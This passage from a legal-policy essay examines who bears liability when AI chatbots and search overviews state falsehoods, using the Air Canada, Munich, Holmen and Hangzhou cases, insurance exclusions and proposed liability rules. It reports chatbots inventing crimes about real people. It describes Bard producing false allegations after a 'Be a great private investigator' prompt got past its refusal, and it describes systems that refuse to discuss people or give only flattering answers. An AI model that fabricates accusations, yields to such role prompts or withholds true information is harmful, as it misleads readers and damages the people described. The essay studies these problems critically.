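The courts seem to disagree about how much users should check AI output. A presiding judge at the Hangzhou court writes in a comment on the case that the public should verify it in several ways and never treat it as an authority. That is sound advice for someone asking a general chatbot about a university, but it works less well for an airline's own chatbot, because the airline is the best source on its own fares.

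Moffatt's award was also closer to enforcing a promise than the reasoning suggests. Damages for a careless statement are supposed to put the person where they would have been without it. Moffatt said the flights would not have happened at such short notice at full price. Rivers still awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which is roughly what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's answer.

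The Hangzhou case is of limited help to Harlow. A business that uses a chatbot to explain its own guarantee is arguably using it to convey its own terms, and customers have good reason to believe what they read. The case might also have gone differently if the chatbot had accused someone of a crime. The court stressed that Liang complained only of a financial loss, not of harm to his property or personal rights, which in Chinese law include reputation. A purely financial loss could not by itself make the company's conduct unlawful.

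### Who pays in the end

Harlow could try to recover the homeowner's loss from the company that supplied the model. Their contract may contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. The supplier may have promised to cover certain claims about the model, or Harlow may have promised to cover claims about how it uses the model. An indemnity for copyright claims would not cover losses from a false guarantee.

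The contract may also limit what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the homeowner wins $5,000 for a repair in the fourth year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If Harlow pays $50 a month for the model, it gets back at most $600 from the supplier.

The homeowner didn't sign that contract and can still claim the full $5,000 from Harlow. But the homeowner may have accepted Harlow's own terms of use, which might disclaim the chatbot's answers or require arbitration, as Microsoft's terms did for Jeffery Battle. A company that relies on its terms has to provide them as evidence. Rivers rejected Air Canada's defence based on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, because the airline didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

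Insurance may cover less than a deployer expects. Older business policies often covered AI because nothing in them excluded it. The law firm Fenwick describes a shift towards policies that expressly cover AI or, more commonly, exclude it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use three standard exclusions from ISO, an organisation that drafts insurance policy wording. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which is broad enough to include almost any chatbot built on a trained model.

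Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains what the three forms remove:

| Form | What a business loses cover for when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from its products or completed work |

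The "personal and advertising injury" part of a general liability policy usually covers libel, so CG 40 48 would remove the cover Harlow would want if its chatbot called a rival a fraud.

The homeowner's $5,000 is a financial loss, which general liability policies often don't cover. A business would more likely use errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in its services. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy, which applies even when the policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from an AI.

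As of July 2026, it was not known how many insurers were using these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected them to spread quickly, but thought that some insurers might charge more for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. Google can pay for most lawsuits itself, but a small roofer often can't. An exclusion can therefore leave the homeowner with a good claim that the firm can't pay.

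### From complaint to correction

Compensation doesn't help Harlow much if customers still read in the AI Overview that its owner went to prison. To get the overview corrected, Harlow must first reach someone who can act on its complaint. In Munich, Google insisted on a web form instead of email and then took 22 days to ask the publishers for more information. A form can be useful for collecting the exact query, the wording of the answer and the time, but a company that receives those details by email could forward them to the right team. In the United States, delay can also help prove actual malice.

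Someone then has to compare the answer with its sources. LG München I pointed out that Google had not done this even after the publishers complained. The comparison helps to show which fix might work. If the claim about Harlow's licence appears in the blog, the answer matches its source, so the reviewer also has to check the state register. If the system mixed up Harlow and Harlowe, the reviewer will see the extra letter in the retrieved notice. If no page mentions prison, removing a page won't fix that claim.

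Every available fix can miss the error or remove something useful.

| Fix | How the error can get through | What else the fix may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | The searcher misspells Harlow or asks about "the roofer on Mill Lane" | True answers about Harlow and anyone with the same name |
| Remove a page from retrieval | Another website copies the blog post | Accurate information on the page |
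| Filter the output | "Did time" gets past a filter for "prison" | "Harlow's owner has never been to prison" |
| Retrain the model | The new model invents the claim again, or a different one | Correct answers that the old model gave |

Blocking a name is the bluntest of these. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said went to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor who it had falsely said was accused of sexual harassment. The filter could stop ChatGPT from repeating these stories, but it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing Turley's legal writing or helping a different Brian Hood with his CV. David Mayer, a name many people share, attracted the most attention. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

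Four Canadian privacy regulators later examined how OpenAI handled corrections for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI first had to verify that the information was about the person who complained and that the model had got it wrong. It then considered the case individually. If it couldn't correct the error, it added the person's verified details to a "blocklist" to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers.

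The regulators accepted this as pragmatic but found gaps, most notably when OpenAI couldn't verify whom the information was about. People with common names are therefore the hardest to protect, since OpenAI may be unable to verify their requests and blocking the name alone would also affect everyone who shares it.

OpenAI told the regulators that it can't currently make a trained model forget a particular person. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and the model doesn't store copies of the texts it learned from. OpenAI can filter someone's verified details out of the data for future models, which could help if the model picked up a false story from the web. If the model invented the story, there may be nothing to filter out. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that OpenAI has retired the older models and that the regulators think its new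 safeguards have improved accuracy and made corrections easier.

### Testing the fix

After a fix, someone has to rerun the query in several wordings, because each can retrieve different pages. A tester should try "is Harlow Roofing reliable?", "who owns Harlow Roofing?", "Harlow Roofing tax", the misspelling with an extra letter, and the follow-up questions a searcher might ask in AI Mode.

The tester should also repeat each wording, because the same query can produce different answers. If the false claim appears in one answer out of 50, ten tries in a row will come back clean 82% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82). The tester would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once. A computer can easily run that many, but another program would probably have to read the answers, and it could miss a reworded accusation.

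Google told the Munich court that machine learning had revised the text about the publishers and that the old version no longer appeared. The judges accepted that the overviews had changed, but still saw a risk of repetition because Google couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. Google also hadn't signed a promise to pay a penalty if the violation recurred, which usually removes this risk under German law. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that switching off one answer is not enough. James Keene's experience supports the judges, since he says the false claim about his life sentence came back about a year after he first complained.

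The ruling puts an operator in an awkward position, because an undertaking would commit it to something its engineers can't guarantee. But the operator can always stop showing overviews for searches about the publishers, though this would also remove the accurate ones.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the right to accurate data

People in Europe can also complain to a data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. It protects people but not companies, so LG München I held that the publishers couldn't use it. If Harlow were a Munich firm, its owner could use the GDPR to complain about the invented prison sentence, but the firm couldn't use it to complain about the bankruptcy.

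Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy organisation noyb filed for him, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. Holmen had never been charged with a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine.

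According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that newer versions are less likely to make such errors because they search the web. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) agrees that ChatGPT has stopped telling this story about Holmen, but argues that the false data may remain inside the model and that hiding it from users doesn't satisfy the GDPR.

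This argument is more convincing when a model has learned a wrong fact than when it makes up a story. An earlier noyb complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth, which OpenAI said it could block but not correct. Nobody has shown that the murder story existed in the model in any form before Holmen asked his question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes failed attempts to reproduce the story with ChatGPT and four other chatbots. The article adds that nobody can tell whether Holmen's earlier messages influenced the answer without the full chat history. noyb said it had reconstructed the answer in other accounts, but it had not shared evidence.

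noyb had argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI's Irish office mainly did sales work, but Ireland's regulator had taken the lead by June 2025. Twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. The complaint about the date of birth was also undecided after 19 months, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

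The Canadian regulators got further under their own laws, and three of the four found that OpenAI had failed to meet its accuracy obligations. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not checked their general accuracy about people.

### What an operator should record

The publishers in Munich used copies of the overviews attached to emails and a printout of a results page to prove what Google had displayed. Google said that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had displayed them. The judges questioned whether a company may claim not to know what its own system displayed, but they didn't need to decide because the copies were sufficient proof. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt had a screenshot. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped it.

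An operator that wants to answer such claims properly needs to keep several kinds of record.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The query, the time and the exact answer | What the system displayed |
| Any queries the system added, and the retrieved passages as they read then | Whether a source made the claim |
| The model version, instructions and filters | What produced the error, and whether a fix was in place |
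| The links, warnings and layout | What the reader could have noticed |
| How many people received the answer, and when | How far the claim spread |
| Complaints, reviews, fixes and repeat tests | What the company knew and what it did |

The passages matter because web pages change. If the blogger deletes the post about Harlow's licence, a link to it will no longer show where the claim came from.

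Recording who saw each answer is harder to justify, because the same log would show who searched for medical symptoms or divorce lawyers. An operator could store answers and sources separately from users' identities and delete the identities after a short time, unless someone complains about the answer. For most purposes, Harlow needs only the number of readers and the dates. But Google needs some way to reach those readers if it is to tell the homeowner that Harlow's owner never went to prison.

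## Rules proposed for generated answers

Operators are more likely to spend money on logging answers, comparing them with their sources and testing fixes if false answers also cost them money. Lawyers and legislators have proposed four main rules. The first would make operators immune, as they are for ordinary search results. The second would make them liable only if they fail to correct an error that someone has reported, and the third only if they designed or tested the system carelessly. The fourth would make them pay for every harmful false statement of fact, however careful they were.

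### Immunity

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that removing Section 230 protection "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". This assumes that generative AI has the protection now, but no US court has decided whether it covers AI-generated search answers.

Volokh describes a better argument for immunity in *The First Stab Theory* (The Volokh Conspiracy), though he rejects it. He compares a generated answer to a tip to the police. The law protects people who report a suspicion about a neighbour, even carelessly, because the police will investigate. A generated answer might likewise be a useful first stab at a question, which the searcher can then look into.

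Volokh replies that many people stop at the first answer, especially when they have little to lose. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice loses almost nothing by picking another doctor, but the doctor's practice may fail if enough patients do the same. Pew's figures, which show that people rarely open the links, support him. Someone who lies to the police also risks punishment, and the accused usually gets a hearing, whereas Harlow Roofing gets no chance to reply before the homeowner hires someone else.

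If companies are immune, whoever is harmed by an answer bears the loss. Miers's narrower version would protect a company only when a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards. It wouldn't affect Harlow's case, because the homeowner asked an honest question.

### Notice and blocking

Volokh would make companies act on complaints. He explains how in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of the draft of his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*. If Harlow told Google that Harlow's owner had never been to prison, an employee would look into it and add the false claim to a table of assertions that the system must not display. A separate program would compare each new answer with the table, so nobody would have to retrain the model. If Google ignored the complaint and the claim kept appearing, even a public figure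 could win a libel suit.

The burden is modest because the company investigates only what people report. Volokh points out that a newspaper reporter who hears that a story is wrong also has to look into it, and even a bookshop can't ignore such a complaint. He expects the filter to miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences, and would require only reasonable steps. A company that says filtering is impossible should have to prove it. In 2023 he thought a company whose model could pass a bar exam could probably also detect a claim that a named person had embezzled money, and models have improved greatly since then.

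He would not make the company settle real disputes. If a credible source accuses someone who denies the accusation, he is inclined to let the system keep reporting it. The rule therefore works well for the invented prison sentence (version F) but less well for the faithful paraphrase of the blog (C), where Harlow and Google could argue about whether an angry customer is a credible source.

People can also abuse a complaints system. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that someone might use an unsupported complaint to remove true information, as has happened with copyright notices. But the greatest drawback is that nobody pays for harm done before the complaint. Harlow could lose customers for months without knowing why.

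A proposal from the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would give Harlow even less. It would treat the company behind a language model as the provider of a false statement only if the claimant meets a list of conditions, including proving concrete injury and showing that the company unreasonably failed to act after notice. Harlow would have to complain to the company, give it time to act, and then identify a customer it had lost.

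### Reasonable design and testing

Under a negligence rule, Harlow could also recover its early losses if it could show that Google had skipped a reasonable precaution. Volokh suggests several in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A system that invents most of its quotations could stop using quotation marks, and a system about to accuse someone of misconduct could recheck its answer before giving it. Volokh got the second idea from ChatGPT, which told him that a law professor had faced allegations of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim when asked for details.

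He would also ask whether the company had thought about the risk at all. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and self-harm, but he found no mention of libel or reputation in it.

Henderson and colleagues propose a similar rule with a different argument. Liability would depend only on whether the company had designed the system using standard practices for reducing false statements, regardless of what anyone there knew or intended. A company that followed agreed best practices would be safe from liability. For example, a search engine shouldn't use a purely generative tool when it claims to identify things on the internet. Current law discourages companies from studying their errors, because doing so creates evidence of what they knew. The proposal would also remove this disincentive.

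This proposal has two difficulties. The actual malice standard comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, so judges would have to agree that it matters less for AI. And if the industry writes the best practices, large companies will set the standard that courts judge them by, as they did in Walters's case, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

Volokh is more worried about litigation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he expects each side to hire experts and some juries to find even the best design unreasonable because it let a falsehood through. Google can afford that, but a start-up may not be able to get insurance. A reporter writing about a governor knows that carelessness alone won't lead to liability, but an AI system can't reliably tell a public figure from a private one, so its maker may have it treat everyone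 cautiously. He calls the choice "a hard call". Under this rule, the operator pays for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and the victim bears the rest.

### Strict liability

Hardly anyone who has studied the question closely wants operators to pay for every harmful falsehood. Henderson and colleagues think this would threaten to shut down the industry. But there is a reasonable case for it. The operator earns money from its answers and can spread the cost of errors over billions of them, while a single bad answer could ruin Harlow. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Justice Byron White's remark that businesses outside the media must pay for the damage they do "as a cost of doing business". Volokh uses the remark to defend negligence liability, but taken literally it better supports strict liability.

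In the United States, the rule would also conflict with *Gertz*, in which the Supreme Court ruled out liability for libel without fault, at least for matters of public concern. The German orders to stop come closest to the rule, but they don't compensate people for lost jobs.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator gives a million answers a year about small firms, and one in 100 contains a damaging falsehood. Of these 10,000 false answers, one in 100 loses the firm a job that would have earned it $2,000. The average loss is $20 per false answer, and the firms lose $200,000 a year in total.

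The operator earns 5 cents an answer, or $50,000 in total. It could check every answer automatically for 4 cents each, or $40,000. This would catch 80% of the false answers, preventing $160,000 of harm and leaving $40,000 of harm. It could instead block only the claims that firms report, which would cost $5,000 and prevent 1,000 false answers, or $20,000 of harm.

The table shows the operator's yearly profit or loss from each choice, after any damages.

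| Rule | Carry on | Check every answer | Stop answering | What it does | Harm the firms bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 | Carries on | $200,000 |
| Notice | $45,000, if it blocks reported claims | $9,000 | $0 | Carries on and blocks reported claims | $180,000 |
| Negligence | –$110,000 | $10,000 | $0 | Checks | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | –$150,000 | –$30,000 | $0 | Stops answering | $0 |

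Under the notice rule, the operator blocks reported claims because ignoring them would cost $20,000 in damages, but it has no reason to look for unreported ones. Under negligence, a court would probably expect the operator to run the check, which costs $40,000 and prevents $160,000 in harm. An operator that skipped it would owe the firms that $160,000. Under strict liability, the operator must also pay for the errors the check misses, and it would lose money on any answer it gave.

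If each answer is worth 20 cents to a reader, silence is a poor result here because readers would lose $200,000 of benefit, while checking and the remaining harm would together cost $80,000. The operator ignores most of that benefit because it earns only 5 cents an answer. If it earned 10 cents, it would check the answers, compensate the firms for the remaining errors and keep $20,000.

A negligence rule can also lead an operator to stop offering answers. If the check cost 6 cents instead of 4, it would still prevent far more harm than it cost, so a court would still expect it, but the operator would lose $10,000 by checking. Even if the check cost 4 cents, spending $15,000 a year on defending lawsuits would eliminate the operator's profit.

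These results depend heavily on how many firms sue. Many will never see the false answer, and others won't be able to prove how much money it cost them. If only one in ten recovers its loss, an operator under strict liability pays $20,000 in damages and keeps $30,000 if it carries on without checking, but keeps only $6,000 if it checks. It then has no reason to check every answer under any of the four rules. So a strict rule that victims can rarely use may protect them less than a milder rule that a regulator enforces.

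### Whether operators would stop answering

Harlow is the sort of firm an operator would drop first. Answers about it bring in little money, and Harlowe Roofing's almost identical name makes mistakes likely. Leaving Harlow out would protect it from the false claim that it is bankrupt, but would also hide the fact that it is licensed. If a homeowner asked for good local roofers and the system named only large chains, Harlow would lose work but could not sue, because no one would have made a false statement about it.

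Henderson and colleagues warn of systems that refuse to discuss people or give only favourable information about them. A homeowner using such a system would never learn that a roofer really had lost its licence. Favourable text is technically easier to produce than true text. They note that several models can tell positive from negative writing with over 97% accuracy on a popular test, while automatic fact-checking remained unreliable in 2023.

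There is some evidence that companies respond in this way. Henderson and colleagues found that Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Henderson had been accused of. When they began the same query with "Be a great private investigator", it produced detailed false allegations. ChatGPT's refusal to write Brian Hood's or Jonathan Turley's name is closer to what critics of liability fear, since it had produced false stories about both men. But after the Munich publishers complained, Google's system kept writing about them and added a warning about the mix-up.

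None of this shows how a general liability rule would affect small firms. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (2026), Manic predicts that answer engines will stop naming ambiguous businesses, but no study appears to have compared how often AI Overviews named small firms in Germany before and after the Munich judgment. The prediction is plausible, and Google is in the best position to test it.

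### What suits the reader and what suits the firm

The notice rule protects Harlow much better than it protects the homeowner. Harlow has good reason to complain if an answer falsely says that its owner went to prison, but none if the answer falsely says that Harlow is insured. The homeowner would discover that second error only after losing the deposit. Someone might still report a dangerous error, such as The Volokh Conspiracy's example of an invented quotation from a reputable medical source, which a company could easily block once it knew.

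| Rule | The reader | The person or firm described |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Tolerable where errors are cheap and easy to check, but poor for medical or safety advice | Poor, since they can't protect themselves by checking |
| Notice | Weak, because flattering errors often go unreported | Good for stopping a repeated claim, but no help with earlier losses |
| Negligence | Good for injuries, less certain for lost money | Good, if they can prove the loss and the missing precaution |
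| Strict liability | Full compensation, but perhaps fewer useful answers | Full compensation, but a risk of disappearing from answers |

The argument that a generated answer is only a first stab is much stronger against the homeowner than against Harlow, because a homeowner about to pay a deposit can ask to see the insurance certificate. An operator might therefore fairly owe less to its readers than to the people it describes, except where an error could injure someone. Courts applying negligence law can make that distinction by requiring more care with accusations of crime and advice about mushrooms than with a museum's opening date.

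### Proposals in Washington

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (*S. 1993*), under which an online service would lose its immunity if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". The bill would settle the open question about the paraphrase (C) in Harlow's favour, though Harlow would still have to prove libel. It is broader than it needs to be, because it would probably also remove protection for an accurate quotation with its source (B) that appears in a generated answer.

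Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent at the end of 2023. The attempt failed because Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Nolan reports, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the bill's opponents.

Hawley's next attempt, with Senator Dick Durbin, was the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, which treats AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Unlike ordinary product liability, the bill covers "financial or reputational injury", so in principle it could help both the homeowner and Harlow. A developer would be liable in negligence for careless design or inadequate warnings,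 and strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken all possible care, but a false answer alone would not make it liable.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* poses several problems for a case like Harlow's. It lets individuals and government lawyers sue but doesn't mention companies, so Harlow's owner might have a claim when the firm has none. One of its findings describes the bill as setting product rules "without implicating expressive speech", which Google could cite to argue that the bill doesn't cover answers. The bill also has no provision on Section 230, so an operator could still try that defence.

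If the homeowner sued under the act over the ten-year guarantee that Harlow's own chatbot promised, a court would normally have to dismiss the claim against Harlow if the model's developer was in the case and could pay. This is odd, because Harlow knows how long its guarantee lasts and the developer doesn't. The homeowner could probably still sue Harlow under state law. More sensibly, the bill would forbid developers to limit their liability unreasonably in contracts with deployers, which might invalidate the $600 cap in Harlow's contract.

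The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracking page, still lists it as introduced. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, but let states keep enforcing laws of general applicability. It doesn't mention Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the new standard would serve the same purpose as Section 230 by shielding AI companies. That may be true when a user commits fraud with a model, but it is doubtful for search answers. The homeowner did nothing unlawful by asking about Harlow, and no third party made up the prison sentence. State libel law is also a law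 of general applicability, so states could probably still enforce it.

Other proposals from 2026 would pull the law in different directions:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would repeal Section 230 entirely, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Harlow could then sue over the ordinary link (A) as well.
- Under Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, third parties would face fewer obstacles when they sue the companies that develop AI, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.
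- A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, so it would not help with a false answer.
- Senators have also discussed a duty of care for AI developers, which Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) links to catastrophic harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would override state AI laws.

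None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In the review that Volokh quotes, Goldberg predicted that Congress might well limit liability for AI libel after a few expensive court decisions, as it did for internet services in 1996. US courts have not yet issued such decisions, and the best-known bills would increase liability.

### The European Union's new product rules

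The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems, whether or not people pay for it. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

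The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and to data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover damage to reputation. Only natural persons can claim, so Harlow, as a firm, couldn't claim even if reputation were covered. Its owner might have a claim if the false story about prison caused diagnosed depression, but not for the insult itself. The homeowner couldn't recover the deposit, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

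A reader who ate a poisonous mushroom after an AI Overview called it safe would have a much better case, though not a certain one. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. An operator would argue that its answer is information, as the newspaper's plant advice was in the *KRONE* case under the old directive, and the reader would argue that the software that wrote the answer was defective. No court has decided the point, but the reader seems to have the better argument, because this software is meant to write correct answers, while a mistake in an e-book doesn't make the e-book's software faulty.

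The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. National law would still have decided which types of harm counted, so the directive could have helped with damage to reputation where national law requires fault. It would have helped Harlow only to a limited extent, because a search engine is probably not a high-risk system, and for other systems courts could presume the link between fault and output only if it was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that the member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. A firm in Harlow's position that wants compensation for lost customers still has to rely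 on the law of its own country.
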